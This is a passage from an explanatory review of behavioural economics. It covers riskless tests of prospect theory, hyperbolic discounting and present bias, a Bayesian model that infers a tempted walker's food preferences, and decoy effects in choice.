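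Oprea's main argument rests on the correlation between people's errors with mirrors and their values for gambles. The correlation stayed above 0.5 in every version of the experiment and was about as strong among people who made no practice errors. But people who answer carelessly in one task probably do so in the other, which alone could produce a correlation. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea wrote that careless answers are the kind of shortcut he designed the mirrors to detect.

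Both sides accept that rough or careless answers can distort these measurements, but they dispute how far this explains the earlier experiments. The error rate on the practice questions was 67.5 per cent for mirrors and 38.8 per cent for gambles. People therefore found mirrors more confusing, and Oprea's results may exaggerate how often people make careless errors in simpler studies.

Having people choose between two options removes part of the problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split instead of imitating the fourfold pattern. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such a test and found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were gambles, but not when they were mirrors. The result did not fit prospect theory perfectly, since only about half took a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of winning. Ferdinand Vieider, in contrast,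 found that people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with gambles.

### Two meanings of preference

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can show the classic pattern without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to. They wrote in 1979 that these departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They never claimed that the pattern was rational or that it appeared only with risk, so finding it in riskless mirrors supports their description of how people behave.

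Wakker thinks the confusion comes partly from the word "preference". Economists usually apply it to whatever people choose, errors included, but Oprea reserves it for what would be best for them. In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea had already presented his results as support for one traditional reading of prospect theory, that it describes the shortcuts people use rather than their tastes. So Wakker's objection is convincing against anyone who thinks mirrors refute prospect theory, but it doesn't settle which choices reveal what people want.

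### Improvable choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) study improvable choices, meaning those that a perfect planner with the same aims and information would make differently.

A choice can be improvable without being a mistake. In the earlier example of the seven gambles, the person was right to stop at the second one, because reading the rest would have taken more effort than it was worth. But the choice was still improvable, because a planner who could compare all seven without effort would find a better gamble. Even a planner for whom thinking takes effort might do better by working out the answer once for many people.

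Bernheim and colleagues also point out that a shortcut can make someone look more rational. Suppose a person dislikes risk but finds it harder to work out how much a particular risk bothers them than to compare average payoffs. When little money is at stake, they might pick the option with the higher average. Their choices would then match a textbook formula perfectly, although they would have chosen differently if thinking took no effort.

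A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options or fails to find the best one. In principle, the person could also have the wrong aims, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove this. For example, a critic might say that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks care too little about their health. The critic could try to show that these people don't know the risks or haven't thought about them. But if they fully understand the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact would prove them wrong.

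To work out what people value, economists first set aside choices that look improvable. The remaining choices, which they accept as evidence of a person's values, form the welfare-relevant domain. Wrongly excluding a good choice is worse than missing a bad one, because another test may still catch the bad one. Excluding a choice that reflects a real taste may lead a government to overrule what people want.

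### Three ways to detect an improvable choice

Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests for improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The first checks for misunderstandings, the second for low confidence, and the third, which Oprea also used, for the same pattern in a riskless task.

In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. A typical choice was between $25 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In half of the choices the safe option was worth $1 more than the gamble, and in the other half it was worth $1 less. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would therefore choose the safe option half the time, but people chose it about three quarters of the time.

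In other tasks, the researchers divided the chance of winning each prize by five, so the choice above became a 20 per cent chance of $25 or a 16 per cent chance of $30. People chose the safer option less often in this version, although expected utility theory implies that they should make the same choice in both. This pattern is known as the common ratio effect.

The line 0.8p + 0.1 can also produce this effect if people recognise when a payment is certain. They would value the 80 per cent chance of $30 at $22.20, so they would take the $25. In the other version, they would value the two options at $6.50 and $6.84, so they would take the riskier one. Imprecise perception could therefore explain the common ratio effect, but so could a real liking for certainty.

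To detect misunderstandings, the researchers asked people to fill in a table with the chance of each outcome and what it would pay. People got 11 per cent of the tables for gambles wrong. They chose the safe option over an uncertain one 75 per cent of the time when they had filled in the table correctly, and 67 per cent when they had not. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, at 15 percentage points compared with 8. Misunderstanding the options therefore doesn't explain either pattern.

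But this test misses many errors. In riskless tasks, people had to choose the larger of two certain payments, at least one of which they had to calculate from a formula. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. The test probably misses even more errors with gambles, where there is more to misunderstand.

In the confidence test, people chose the safe option 43 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. This is the opposite of what critics of risk aversion might expect. The common ratio effect also reversed, from 19 percentage points to −15. An analyst who excluded low-confidence choices would therefore conclude that caution was a real preference and that choosing the risky option was a sign of error.

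Based on the riskless tasks, an analyst would instead treat both patterns as errors. When people chose before filling in any tables, they picked the option that corresponded to the safe one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for gambles. The common ratio effect was 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for gambles. The three tests led to incompatible conclusions about the same kinds of choice.

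### Why low confidence is hard to interpret

The researchers then asked 600 new people why they had not been completely confident. Some of the possible reasons implied a possible error, such as not understanding the options or using a shortcut that might have failed. Others did not, such as finding the options about equally good or having chosen something that might turn out badly. For gambles, people gave their highest rating to a reason that implied a possible error in only 22 per cent of cases, and to one that did not in 87 per cent. The figures total more than 100 per cent because some people gave several reasons the same top rating.

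The most common reason for low confidence was that the chosen option was risky, which received the top rating in half of all cases. A person who takes a gamble can be sure that it is the right choice for them and still not know whether they will win. People seem to have reported uncertainty about the outcome as a lack of confidence in the choice. In the riskless tasks, reasons that implied a possible error received the top rating in 52 per cent of cases, so a low confidence rating means different things in different tasks.

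### When people know there is no risk

People may have treated the riskless tasks like gambles because they mistook them for gambles. In 12 per cent of the tables for riskless tasks, they described at least one option as risky. In these cases, they chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 percentage points. When they recognised that there was no risk, they chose the "safe" option 53 per cent of the time and the effect was 4 points, close to the 50 per cent and zero expected from people who always choose the larger payment.

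Several versions of the experiment made the absence of risk clearer, or repeated the test with a display modelled on Oprea's boxes:

| Version of the experiment | Safe choices, gambles | "Safe" choices, no risk | Common ratio effect, gambles | Common ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices before tables | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Tables before choices | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
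| Explicit reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Display like Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Display like Oprea's, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

The pattern weakened sharply in the riskless tasks but remained strong for gambles. With the display like Oprea's, 75 per cent of people got at least one practice question wrong, the same share as in his experiment. In the riskless tasks, those who got them all right chose the "safe" option 49 per cent of the time and showed no common ratio effect. With gambles, they chose it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for everyone else.

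This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that careless people use the same shortcuts in both tasks, because the careful people should then have been less cautious with gambles. Oprea had found a slight difference in that direction in his own data. Bernheim and colleagues also found in their main experiment that errors on the practice questions predicted later confusion, even though people had received corrections. This weakens Oprea's argument that practice had removed the confusion, but the two experiments used different questions.

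People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with the explicit reminder, 82 per cent said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48 per cent said they had for gambles. Those who calculated in the riskless tasks showed the pattern only weakly there, but strongly with gambles.

Doubts about arithmetic may explain some of what remained. In another experiment with 375 people, the researchers varied which payment appeared as a number and which as a formula. When the second option paid more, people chose it 93 per cent of the time if only the first was a formula, but 84 per cent of the time if only the second was. They seem to have avoided payments they had to work out. The effect was much weaker when the first option paid more, so the evidence is only suggestive.

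Bernheim and colleagues make a strong case that people's behaviour in riskless tasks is weak evidence of whether their choices between gambles are errors. This does not show that those choices reflect real tastes, because the table test misses many errors and no other test has proved reliable. Bernheim and colleagues also used only tasks with gains, so they did not test loss aversion or the loss half of the fourfold pattern.

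### Limit, error or taste

A shared limit matters most clearly in how people learn the odds. Oprea notes that when people learn them by trying a gamble repeatedly instead of reading a description, probability weighting can reverse, so that they give rare outcomes too little weight. Limited data could explain much of this. Someone who tries a gamble five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and so would any other agent. The reversal also suggests that people do not simply have a fixed taste for long shots.

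Mistaking a certain payment for a gamble is plainly an error, and someone who refuses a certain gain because of it could have chosen better. Some choices between gambles also seem to be errors by people's own standards. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, cite an experiment in which Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Eighty-two per cent endorsed the rule that changing a part two gambles have in common should not change which is better. People who endorse a rule in general might still stand by a particular choice that broke it, but their endorsement suggests that they did not break it on purpose.

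Caution about small gambles is the best candidate for a real preference, because it was at least as strong among people who understood the task. Telling people the average value of a gamble also seems to have little effect on their choices, so difficulty calculating it is probably not the main cause. But Oprea cites studies in which this caution fades with experience, which would be odd for a settled preference. And even people who know the average still have to work out how much the risk bothers them, which may be harder than calculating the average.

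The cause of loss aversion is less settled. Loss aversion was weaker with mirrors than with gambles, especially among students. The difference could reflect a real dislike of losses, or risk could make a problem harder to think about, as some other experiments have found. Researchers have also reported loss aversion in monkeys, which suggests that it does not depend on misunderstanding written instructions.

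People may also have a taste for simplicity itself. Dong and Mononen describe a person who values a gamble P as:

V(P) = Σ P(x) × u(x) − c(P)

The sum is the ordinary expected utility. The extra term c(P) depends on how the gamble divides the probabilities, but not on the prizes. For example, replacing a 50 per cent chance of $20 with a 25 per cent chance of $20 and a 25 per cent chance of $19.99 lowers the average payout by only a quarter of a cent. But it adds another possible outcome, which may lower the gamble's value to the person by much more. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) has a similar term that can be positive or negative, because some people may prefer complicated gambles.

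Such a formula can describe choices accurately without explaining why people make them. If c(P) is the effort of working out what a gamble is worth, an adviser who does the calculation removes that effort, and the person should then take a complicated gamble whenever it is worth more than the alternative. If the person dislikes complexity itself, following the same advice would make them worse off. Their unaided choices would be the same in both cases, so telling the two apart requires observing what they choose once someone else has done the calculation.

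## Impatience and changing one's mind over time

People often take a small reward now over a larger one later, and often abandon plans to wait that they made when both rewards were far away. They may be giving in to temptation, have good reason to doubt they will get the later reward, or find it hard to work out what a delayed reward is worth. As with choices between gambles, an observer needs to know which explanation applies, because a person who gave in to temptation may have preferred the option she passed up.

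### Discounting and stable plans

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. In exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion:

weight after d days = δ^d

If δ (delta) is 0.99, a reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each day of delay. If one reward comes in d days and another comes s days after it, the ratio of their weights is δ^(d+s) / δ^d = δ^s, which does not depend on d. The comparison therefore stays the same as both rewards come closer. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of Oxford lectures (Crawford, 2012), gives the example of someone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week. With exponential discounting, that person must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks, so despite being very impatient, they never have to abandon a plan.

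In hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

weight after d days = 1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how steep the fall is. If k is 1, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, but the thirty-first day reduces it by only about 3 per cent. Suppose a person with this k can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after:

| When the person compares them | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
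|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | $3.23 | $3.44 |
| 9 days before | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| On the day | $100.00 | $55.00 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the $110. With less than nine days to go, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. The example is extreme, since few people would value $100 in a month at about $3, but any k above 0.1 also produces a reversal with these amounts. Evans and colleagues point out that if the weight given to a reward depends only on the length of the delay, any discounting that is not exponential makes an agent inconsistent over time.

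Economists often use a simpler formula, which David Laibson made popular in 1997. Immediate rewards get full weight, and a reward after d days gets a weight of β × δ^d. If β (beta) is 0.8, every future reward loses a fifth of its value just for not being immediate. Economists call a β below 1 present bias.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

If a person's preferences are going to change, her plans depend on whether she knows it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein notes that theorists therefore have to add an assumption about how people analyse their own future behaviour. A naive agent expects to keep wanting what she wants now. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she will change her mind and plans accordingly.

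Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, retell an example by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of work on their taxes on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they tend to put the work off. A naive person does not foresee this, while a sophisticated one does and might promise in February to pay a friend $100 if she misses the earlier date. This promise is a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts a person's own later choices or penalizes some of them.

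### A failure of self-control

Laibson and the psychologist George Ainslie both used hyperbolic discounting to explain why people give in to temptation. On this view, a person's plan shows what they want, and their later choice is a failure of self-control. According to the review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, hyperbolic curves fit choices between delayed rewards very well, and people with steeper curves tend to have more unhealthy habits. But this correlation is weak evidence that people change their minds, because an exponential discounter with a low δ would also care little about lung cancer in thirty years, and would smoke without ever planning to stop.

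If the explanation is right, the reversal looks like an idiosyncratic error, since no shortage of time, memory or data forces an agent to weight delays this way, and a program that discounts exponentially is, if anything, simpler. But other animals make the error too. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to the more patient option before the impatient one became tempting.

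### Sensible reasons to discount

Future rewards may never arrive. If a reward has the same known chance of disappearing each day, its expected value falls exponentially with delay. In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou showed that the decline is no longer exponential when the risk is unknown. Suppose a stranger promises you a reward, and is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a 50 per cent chance of backing out each day. The promise has a 75 per cent chance of lasting the first day. But if it lasts ten days, the stranger is almost certainly reliable, and the promise has a 99.95 per cent chance of lasting the eleventh. The first day of delay therefore reduces the reward's expected value much more than the eleventh.

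*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the general form of Sozou's argument:

average of e^(−λt) over all possible λ = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time that the reward disappears, and t is the delay. The average is exactly hyperbolic if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones.

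Dasgupta and Maskin noticed that this argument does not explain why people change their minds. Suppose k is 1 and the $100 and the $110 are both still on offer on day 30. The person has then learned that the risk is low. The $110 has a 31 in 32 chance of still being on offer a day later, so it is worth about $106.56, and she should wait for it as planned. Sozou's argument explains why people seem more patient about two distant rewards than about two near ones, but it also predicts that they will become more patient as a particular pair of rewards approaches, which is the opposite of what happens in the tax example.

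Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will come. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush with a better crop that will probably ripen later. At first the bird watches the blackberries, partly because either crop might ripen early. As days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of an early crop shrinks. This matters more for the blackberries because they are worth more, so at some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. The same urge to switch would mislead an animal or a person in an experiment where the rewards come at fixed times.

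Another possibility is that people care about the future as much as the present but cannot see it clearly. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent who is perfectly patient but has to estimate how good each future event will be. The estimates contain random noise, and its variance grows in proportion to the event's distance. As with imprecisely perceived probabilities, the agent does best to move each estimate towards the average, here for events of that kind. The weight that remains on the estimate is:

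D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

In this formula, α is the variance of the noise at a distance of one period, divided by the variance in the true value of such events. Suppose α is 0.1 and these events are worth 1 on average. Ten periods ahead, an event that will be worth 3 seems on average to be worth 2, and one that will be worth −1 seems to be worth 0. Both pleasures and pains look smaller from far away, so a patient agent appears impatient.

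Any agent that has to predict the future with limited information faces a similar problem, so at least part of the apparent impatience here would come from a shared limit. Gabaix and Laibson mention experiments by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys did two computer tasks with the same timing. The monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task but showed very little discounting in a foraging task, so they evidently did not have one fixed level of impatience. Better information also seems to make people more patient. Explaining the advantages of claiming a US state pension later reduced early retirement among older workers by four percentage points.

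### Delayed payments without the delay

The third explanation is that delayed payments are hard to value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay, as Oprea had removed the risk from gambles. Instead of valuing $50 paid in 12 months, people valued an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time. The correct value is $50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64. Nobody had to wait, so any other valuation was a mistake.

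The experiment had 500 participants. Each valued 18 shrunken payments and 18 matching delayed ones by choosing between each payment and a list of smaller amounts. The delays ranged from a week to seven years. The main comparison used only the task each person did first, to keep one task from influencing the other. 254 people did the delay task first, and 246 did the shrinking task first.

People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. They responded too little to the number of steps, and this alone produces a hyperbolic curve. With real delays, people's implied yearly discount rate fell as the wait grew longer, and with shrunken payments it fell 86 per cent as steeply. When the researchers fitted the β and δ formula to the shrunken payments, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85. An economist who didn't know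 about the design would have read that β as present bias, even though the payments involved no delay.

People who gave low values in one task tended to give low values in the other, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions. When people answer the same delay questions twice, months apart, their two sets of answers correlate about as strongly.

In a further experiment, 645 people put a value on delayed payments and then said how certain they were of each answer. They expressed some doubt about three quarters of their answers. As the delay rose from about one month to seven years, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 for the doubtful answers, but only by a factor of 2 for the certain ones. Among answers that people were sure of and repeated when asked again, the decline was a tenth as strong as among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude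 that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline.

This figure seems too precise. People who give confident, consistent answers may also have different tastes from others, and Bernheim and colleagues' work on gambles showed how hard it is to interpret low confidence. The researchers got better evidence by manipulating the task. When they described payments or dates as sums, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds per list, the pattern grew stronger. The time limit may have contributed, but it also makes calculation harder.

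The main objection to Oprea's riskless gambles is that people may have confused one task with another. That is less of a worry here, because people who started with shrunken payments did not yet know that they would be asked about delays. The comparison is still weakened by the fact that the delayed payments were hypothetical while the shrunken ones were real. But when another 500 people chose between real food delivery vouchers, each valid for one week, doubt and inconsistency were again associated with a more hyperbolic pattern.

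As with the gambles, a pocket calculator would not make this error, so it is at most a human limit. Enke and colleagues also note that Gabaix and Laibson's theory in its current form cannot explain the error, because valuing an immediate payment does not require forecasting the future.

### What miscalculation leaves unexplained

The choice between $100 and $110 a day later involves the same one-day wait whether the payments are near or far off. An agent that responds too little to the length of a wait should make the same mistake in both cases, so it has no reason to change its mind. Enke and colleagues also tested this by pushing both payments four to six months into the future. With real delays, this lowered the implied yearly discount rate by three to four percentage points, as present bias predicts. With shrunken payments, adding the same number of steps to both options raised the rate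 by nearly four points. People's doubts about their answers did not predict the effect either.

So miscalculation seems to explain most of the curve that psychologists measure with money, but not the changes of mind that the curve was supposed to explain. These changes are real, but for money they are much smaller than the curve suggests. The final version of the study, *Complexity and Time* (2025), also limits its hypothesis to discount rates "over money".

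Present bias is stronger for work. In 2019, Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin reported in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* that 100 people chose to do 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was at any later date, which gave a β of 0.83. Judging by their predictions of their own choices, the participants anticipated only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias.

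Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, separated the two kinds of reward in one experiment. Over three days, 115 people chose how many strings of characters to copy out at various wages, on the same day or a later one. They received all their pay on the third day, so the researchers could vary the delays before the work and before the money independently. People chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a gap of 10 per cent. The estimates of β were between 0.70 and 0.79 for work and between 0.95 and 1.09 for money. The money estimates show no clear bias overall, although some individuals favoured the present and about as many favoured the future.

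This difference makes sense if the cause is temptation, because people can save money they receive today but experience the boredom of a task while they do it. Difficulty of calculation doesn't explain the results on work well, because the wage and the task are the same on both days. The true bias may be larger than measured, since experimenters usually carry out only one of a person's choices, drawn at random, and Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

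But temptation may not be the only cause. A person who planned ten tasks and now wants to do eight may have learned something since, such as how tired she would be on the day. Or she may have been too optimistic about how much free time she would have. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Gibson and others distinguished between these explanations by examining how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with this kind of optimism.

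### Paying to have fewer options

Commitment devices are useful evidence because the explanations predict that different people will want them. An agent who expects to be tempted would want to restrict her later choices, but Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent would not, because she changes her mind when she sees the future more clearly and her later self knows more.

People sometimes restrict their own future choices. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savers who put money for Christmas in accounts they cannot draw on in the summer. Cerrone and colleagues list field studies in which people set themselves strict deadlines, locked up their savings or signed contracts that encouraged them to work harder. A person who only had trouble with the arithmetic would gain nothing from these arrangements.

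Demand for commitment is an imperfect measure of temptation. Naive or optimistic people can be tempted and still see no need for a commitment device, so low demand does not show that people have self-control. High demand can also mislead, because some people may accept an offer of commitment out of confusion. Mariana Carrera and others found in 2022 that making people more aware of their own present bias could reduce their demand for commitment, whereas a simple theory predicts an increase.

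### Two walks to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built temptation into preference inference. In their model, a walker crosses a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat, and an observer who sees only the route has to infer which food the walker prefers. The walker follows softmax choice, but the expected utility of each action now depends on delay:

EU(a, s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(a′, s′, d + 1)

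Here s is a place on the grid, a is an action the walker could take there, and d is how far in the future the walker would take it. U(s, a) is the action's immediate utility, which the model discounts hyperbolically. The second term adds up the utility that follows, where s′ is the next place and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there.

The two types of agent differ only in how they predict a′. A naive walker assumes she will choose at s′ as if s′ were d + 1 steps away. A sophisticated walker assumes she will choose as if d were 0, which is correct because d is always 0 at the moment of action.

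A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces two different routes. Suppose a donut is worth 6, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 12, and k is 1. The direct route to the cafe passes a donut shop. A second branch of the shop is slightly nearer to the start, in another direction, and a longer route to the cafe passes no donut shops.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the donut shop on the way |
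|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 5 | 1.00 | – |
| Donut shop on the way | 6 | 0.86 | 6.00 |
| Cafe, direct route | 8 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Cafe, longer route | 10 | 1.09 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the direct route but goes into the donut shop when she reaches it. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.86 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route and eats at the cafe. If the longer route didn't exist, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

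A consistent walker would not take Alice's route, because she would either go to the nearer donut shop or walk on to the cafe. If k is 1, Alice's route implies that the cafe is worth more than 9 to her, or she would not have set off for it, and less than 18, or she would have resisted the donut. Beth's route implies a value between 11 and 18, because above 18 she could have walked past the donuts without giving in.

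The observer in the model is not given k or the walker's type. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, type, k and noise is, given the route. Evans and colleagues also gave each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a food could be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

They then gave the model three episodes with the same walker, who eats at a donut shop in two of them and takes Beth's detour to the cafe in the third. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, because that preference fits all three episodes if the walker twice gave in to temptation, while a preference for donuts does not explain the detour. The probability rises if the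 model initially assigns a low probability to very noisy behaviour.

### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues showed the routes to people as well. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's route. They had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice and knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

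The second experiment left out this background, and people wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's in which she also passes a closed noodle shop. Temptation was less popular than simpler explanations. One person thought that Alice did not know about the nearer donut shop, and another that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and settled for the cafe. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. Temptation scored lower because it produces these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the example above.

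In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 27 of them (54 per cent) concluded that the walker preferred the cafe. A majority that small could easily be due to chance. But if people simply assumed that a walker prefers whatever she chooses most often, nearly all of them would have said donuts.

These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They don't show that either are correct, because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences to discover. People may also be too quick to attribute others' choices to temptation. The economist Fedyk found that participants expected present bias in other people's work choices but showed almost no awareness of their own. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgement.

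### If the cause is not temptation

The inference about the cafe depends on how strong temptation is. In the example, temptation can produce Alice's route only if k is above 0.1. Below that, if she likes the cafe enough to set out for it, she also likes it enough to walk past the donuts. An observer who took k from experiments with money would probably set it too high, because much of the curve in those experiments comes from miscalculation. The observer would then treat too many donut purchases as lapses and overestimate how much people like the cafe.

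Evans and colleagues avoid this mistake because their model infers k from the walks themselves. The walks are also better evidence of temptation than choices between payments, because Alice changes her mind about the same two meals as they come closer, which miscalculation does not explain, and because a donut, unlike money, gives pleasure at once. It is therefore safer to infer temptation from choices about meals and chores than from choices about savings. If someone takes $40 today over $50 in a year, an observer has little reason to assume that she secretly wanted to wait, and should first check whether she worked out what waiting was worth.

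But the model considers only some of the possible causes. Suppose Alice could judge both meals only roughly at the start and more accurately at the shop door, as in Gabaix and Laibson's theory. Her final choice was then better informed, and the same route supports the opposite conclusion, that she prefers the donut. In the three episodes, the two donuts would be evidence that she likes donuts, and only the detour would favour the cafe.

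One way to find out is to tell Alice, before she sets off, that she will want a donut when she gets to the shop. If donuts are a temptation she would rather avoid, she should take the longer route, as Beth does. If she only needed a closer look to know what she wanted, she should go to the nearer donut shop.

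## Decoy effects in people, animals and slime moulds

People's choices between two options can change when someone adds a third that hardly anybody wants. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. Researchers have looked for it in people, birds, bees, worms and a slime mould with no nervous system, so it is a good case for the comparison test, which means checking whether agents built differently make the same error.

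Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, illustrate the effect with three beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so the choice between them depends on how much someone cares about quality. The decoy costs the same as the target and is worse, so nobody has a reason to buy it. Choice theorists say the target dominates the decoy, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because it costs more. Adding the decoy tends to draw people towards the target.

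### The axiom that decoys break

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that a person's preference between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. An ideal agent who prefers the $2.60 beer to the $1.80 one will not switch because the shop has added a worse beer. When choices are partly random, the axiom requires the ratio between the two probabilities to stay the same:

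P(a) / P(b) with only a and b on offer = P(a) / P(b) with c on offer too

Suppose 40 per cent of customers buy the target and 60 per cent buy the competitor. If the decoy then attracts 10 per cent of customers, it should leave 36 per cent for the target and 54 per cent for the competitor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Softmax choice always preserves this ratio, because the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b is exp(α × (EU(a) − EU(b))), which does not depend on the third option.

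A weaker principle, regularity, requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. If the decoy took all its customers from the competitor, the target would have 40 per cent and the competitor 50 per cent, which would break independence of irrelevant alternatives but not regularity. If the target's share rose to 45 per cent, both principles would be broken.

Breaking these principles is not always a mistake. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner may order the dish that used to be the most expensive. The new dish is relevant because this diner cares about how a dish compares with the rest of the menu.

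### Decoys in people

Huber and colleagues had 153 business students choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two attributes. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent when they added a decoy. Across all the products, the share of the option the decoy was meant to favour rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain was 9 percentage points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

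Decoys raised the target's share by 13 points when they matched its strength but were worse on its weak attribute, as in the beer example, and by only 4 points when they matched its weakness but were worse on its strong attribute. More extreme decoys, such as a beer rated 30 instead of 40, did not work better. This counts against one possible explanation, that seeing a beer rated 40 makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller, because a beer rated 30 should then have a larger effect.

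The effect seems to depend heavily on how people learn about the options. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 19 studies in which people could perceive at least one attribute directly instead of reading a number for it. The effect appeared when numbers described the options, but typically not when people tasted drinks, for example, or chose between hotel rooms from prices and photographs. Frederick and colleagues therefore doubt that it matters much in practice.

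Joel Huber and others replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people easily notice that the decoy is worse than the target and do not already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor. This is a reasonable defence of the original experiments, but many everyday choices do not meet these conditions. Mikhail Spektor and colleagues have also reversed the effect in a visual task by arranging the options in a triangle.

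### Why a limited agent might respond to a decoy

A shopper can easily see that $1.80 is less than $2.60. Giving each beer an overall score is harder, because they have to decide how many dollars a point of quality is worth. Huber and colleagues suggested that people who want to save effort may make the easy choice between the target and the decoy, and never properly consider the competitor.

Comparing options in pairs saves effort only if each comparison is much easier than scoring an option. Comparing every pair among ten beers on two attributes takes 90 comparisons, while scoring the beers takes only one score each. Scoring would be easier for a computer that already had a fixed exchange rate between dollars and quality. Saving effort therefore explains the decoy effect only for agents that find it hard to combine different attributes.

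In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues argued that an agent whose overall scores for the options are noisy can choose better by also considering how the options rank on each attribute. A dominated option can make these rankings more informative about the other options.

In a simplified example, a shopper can tell which of two beers is cheaper and which is better, but not by how much. Each beer has a score for cheapness and a score for quality, both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its total value is their sum. The higher of two random scores averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so each has an expected total of 1, and the shopper has no reason to prefer either.

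The shop then adds a decoy with the lowest quality and a price between the other two. Of three random scores, the highest averages 0.75, the middle one 0.50 and the lowest 0.25:

| Beer | Expected cheapness | Expected quality | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Competitor | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Decoy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

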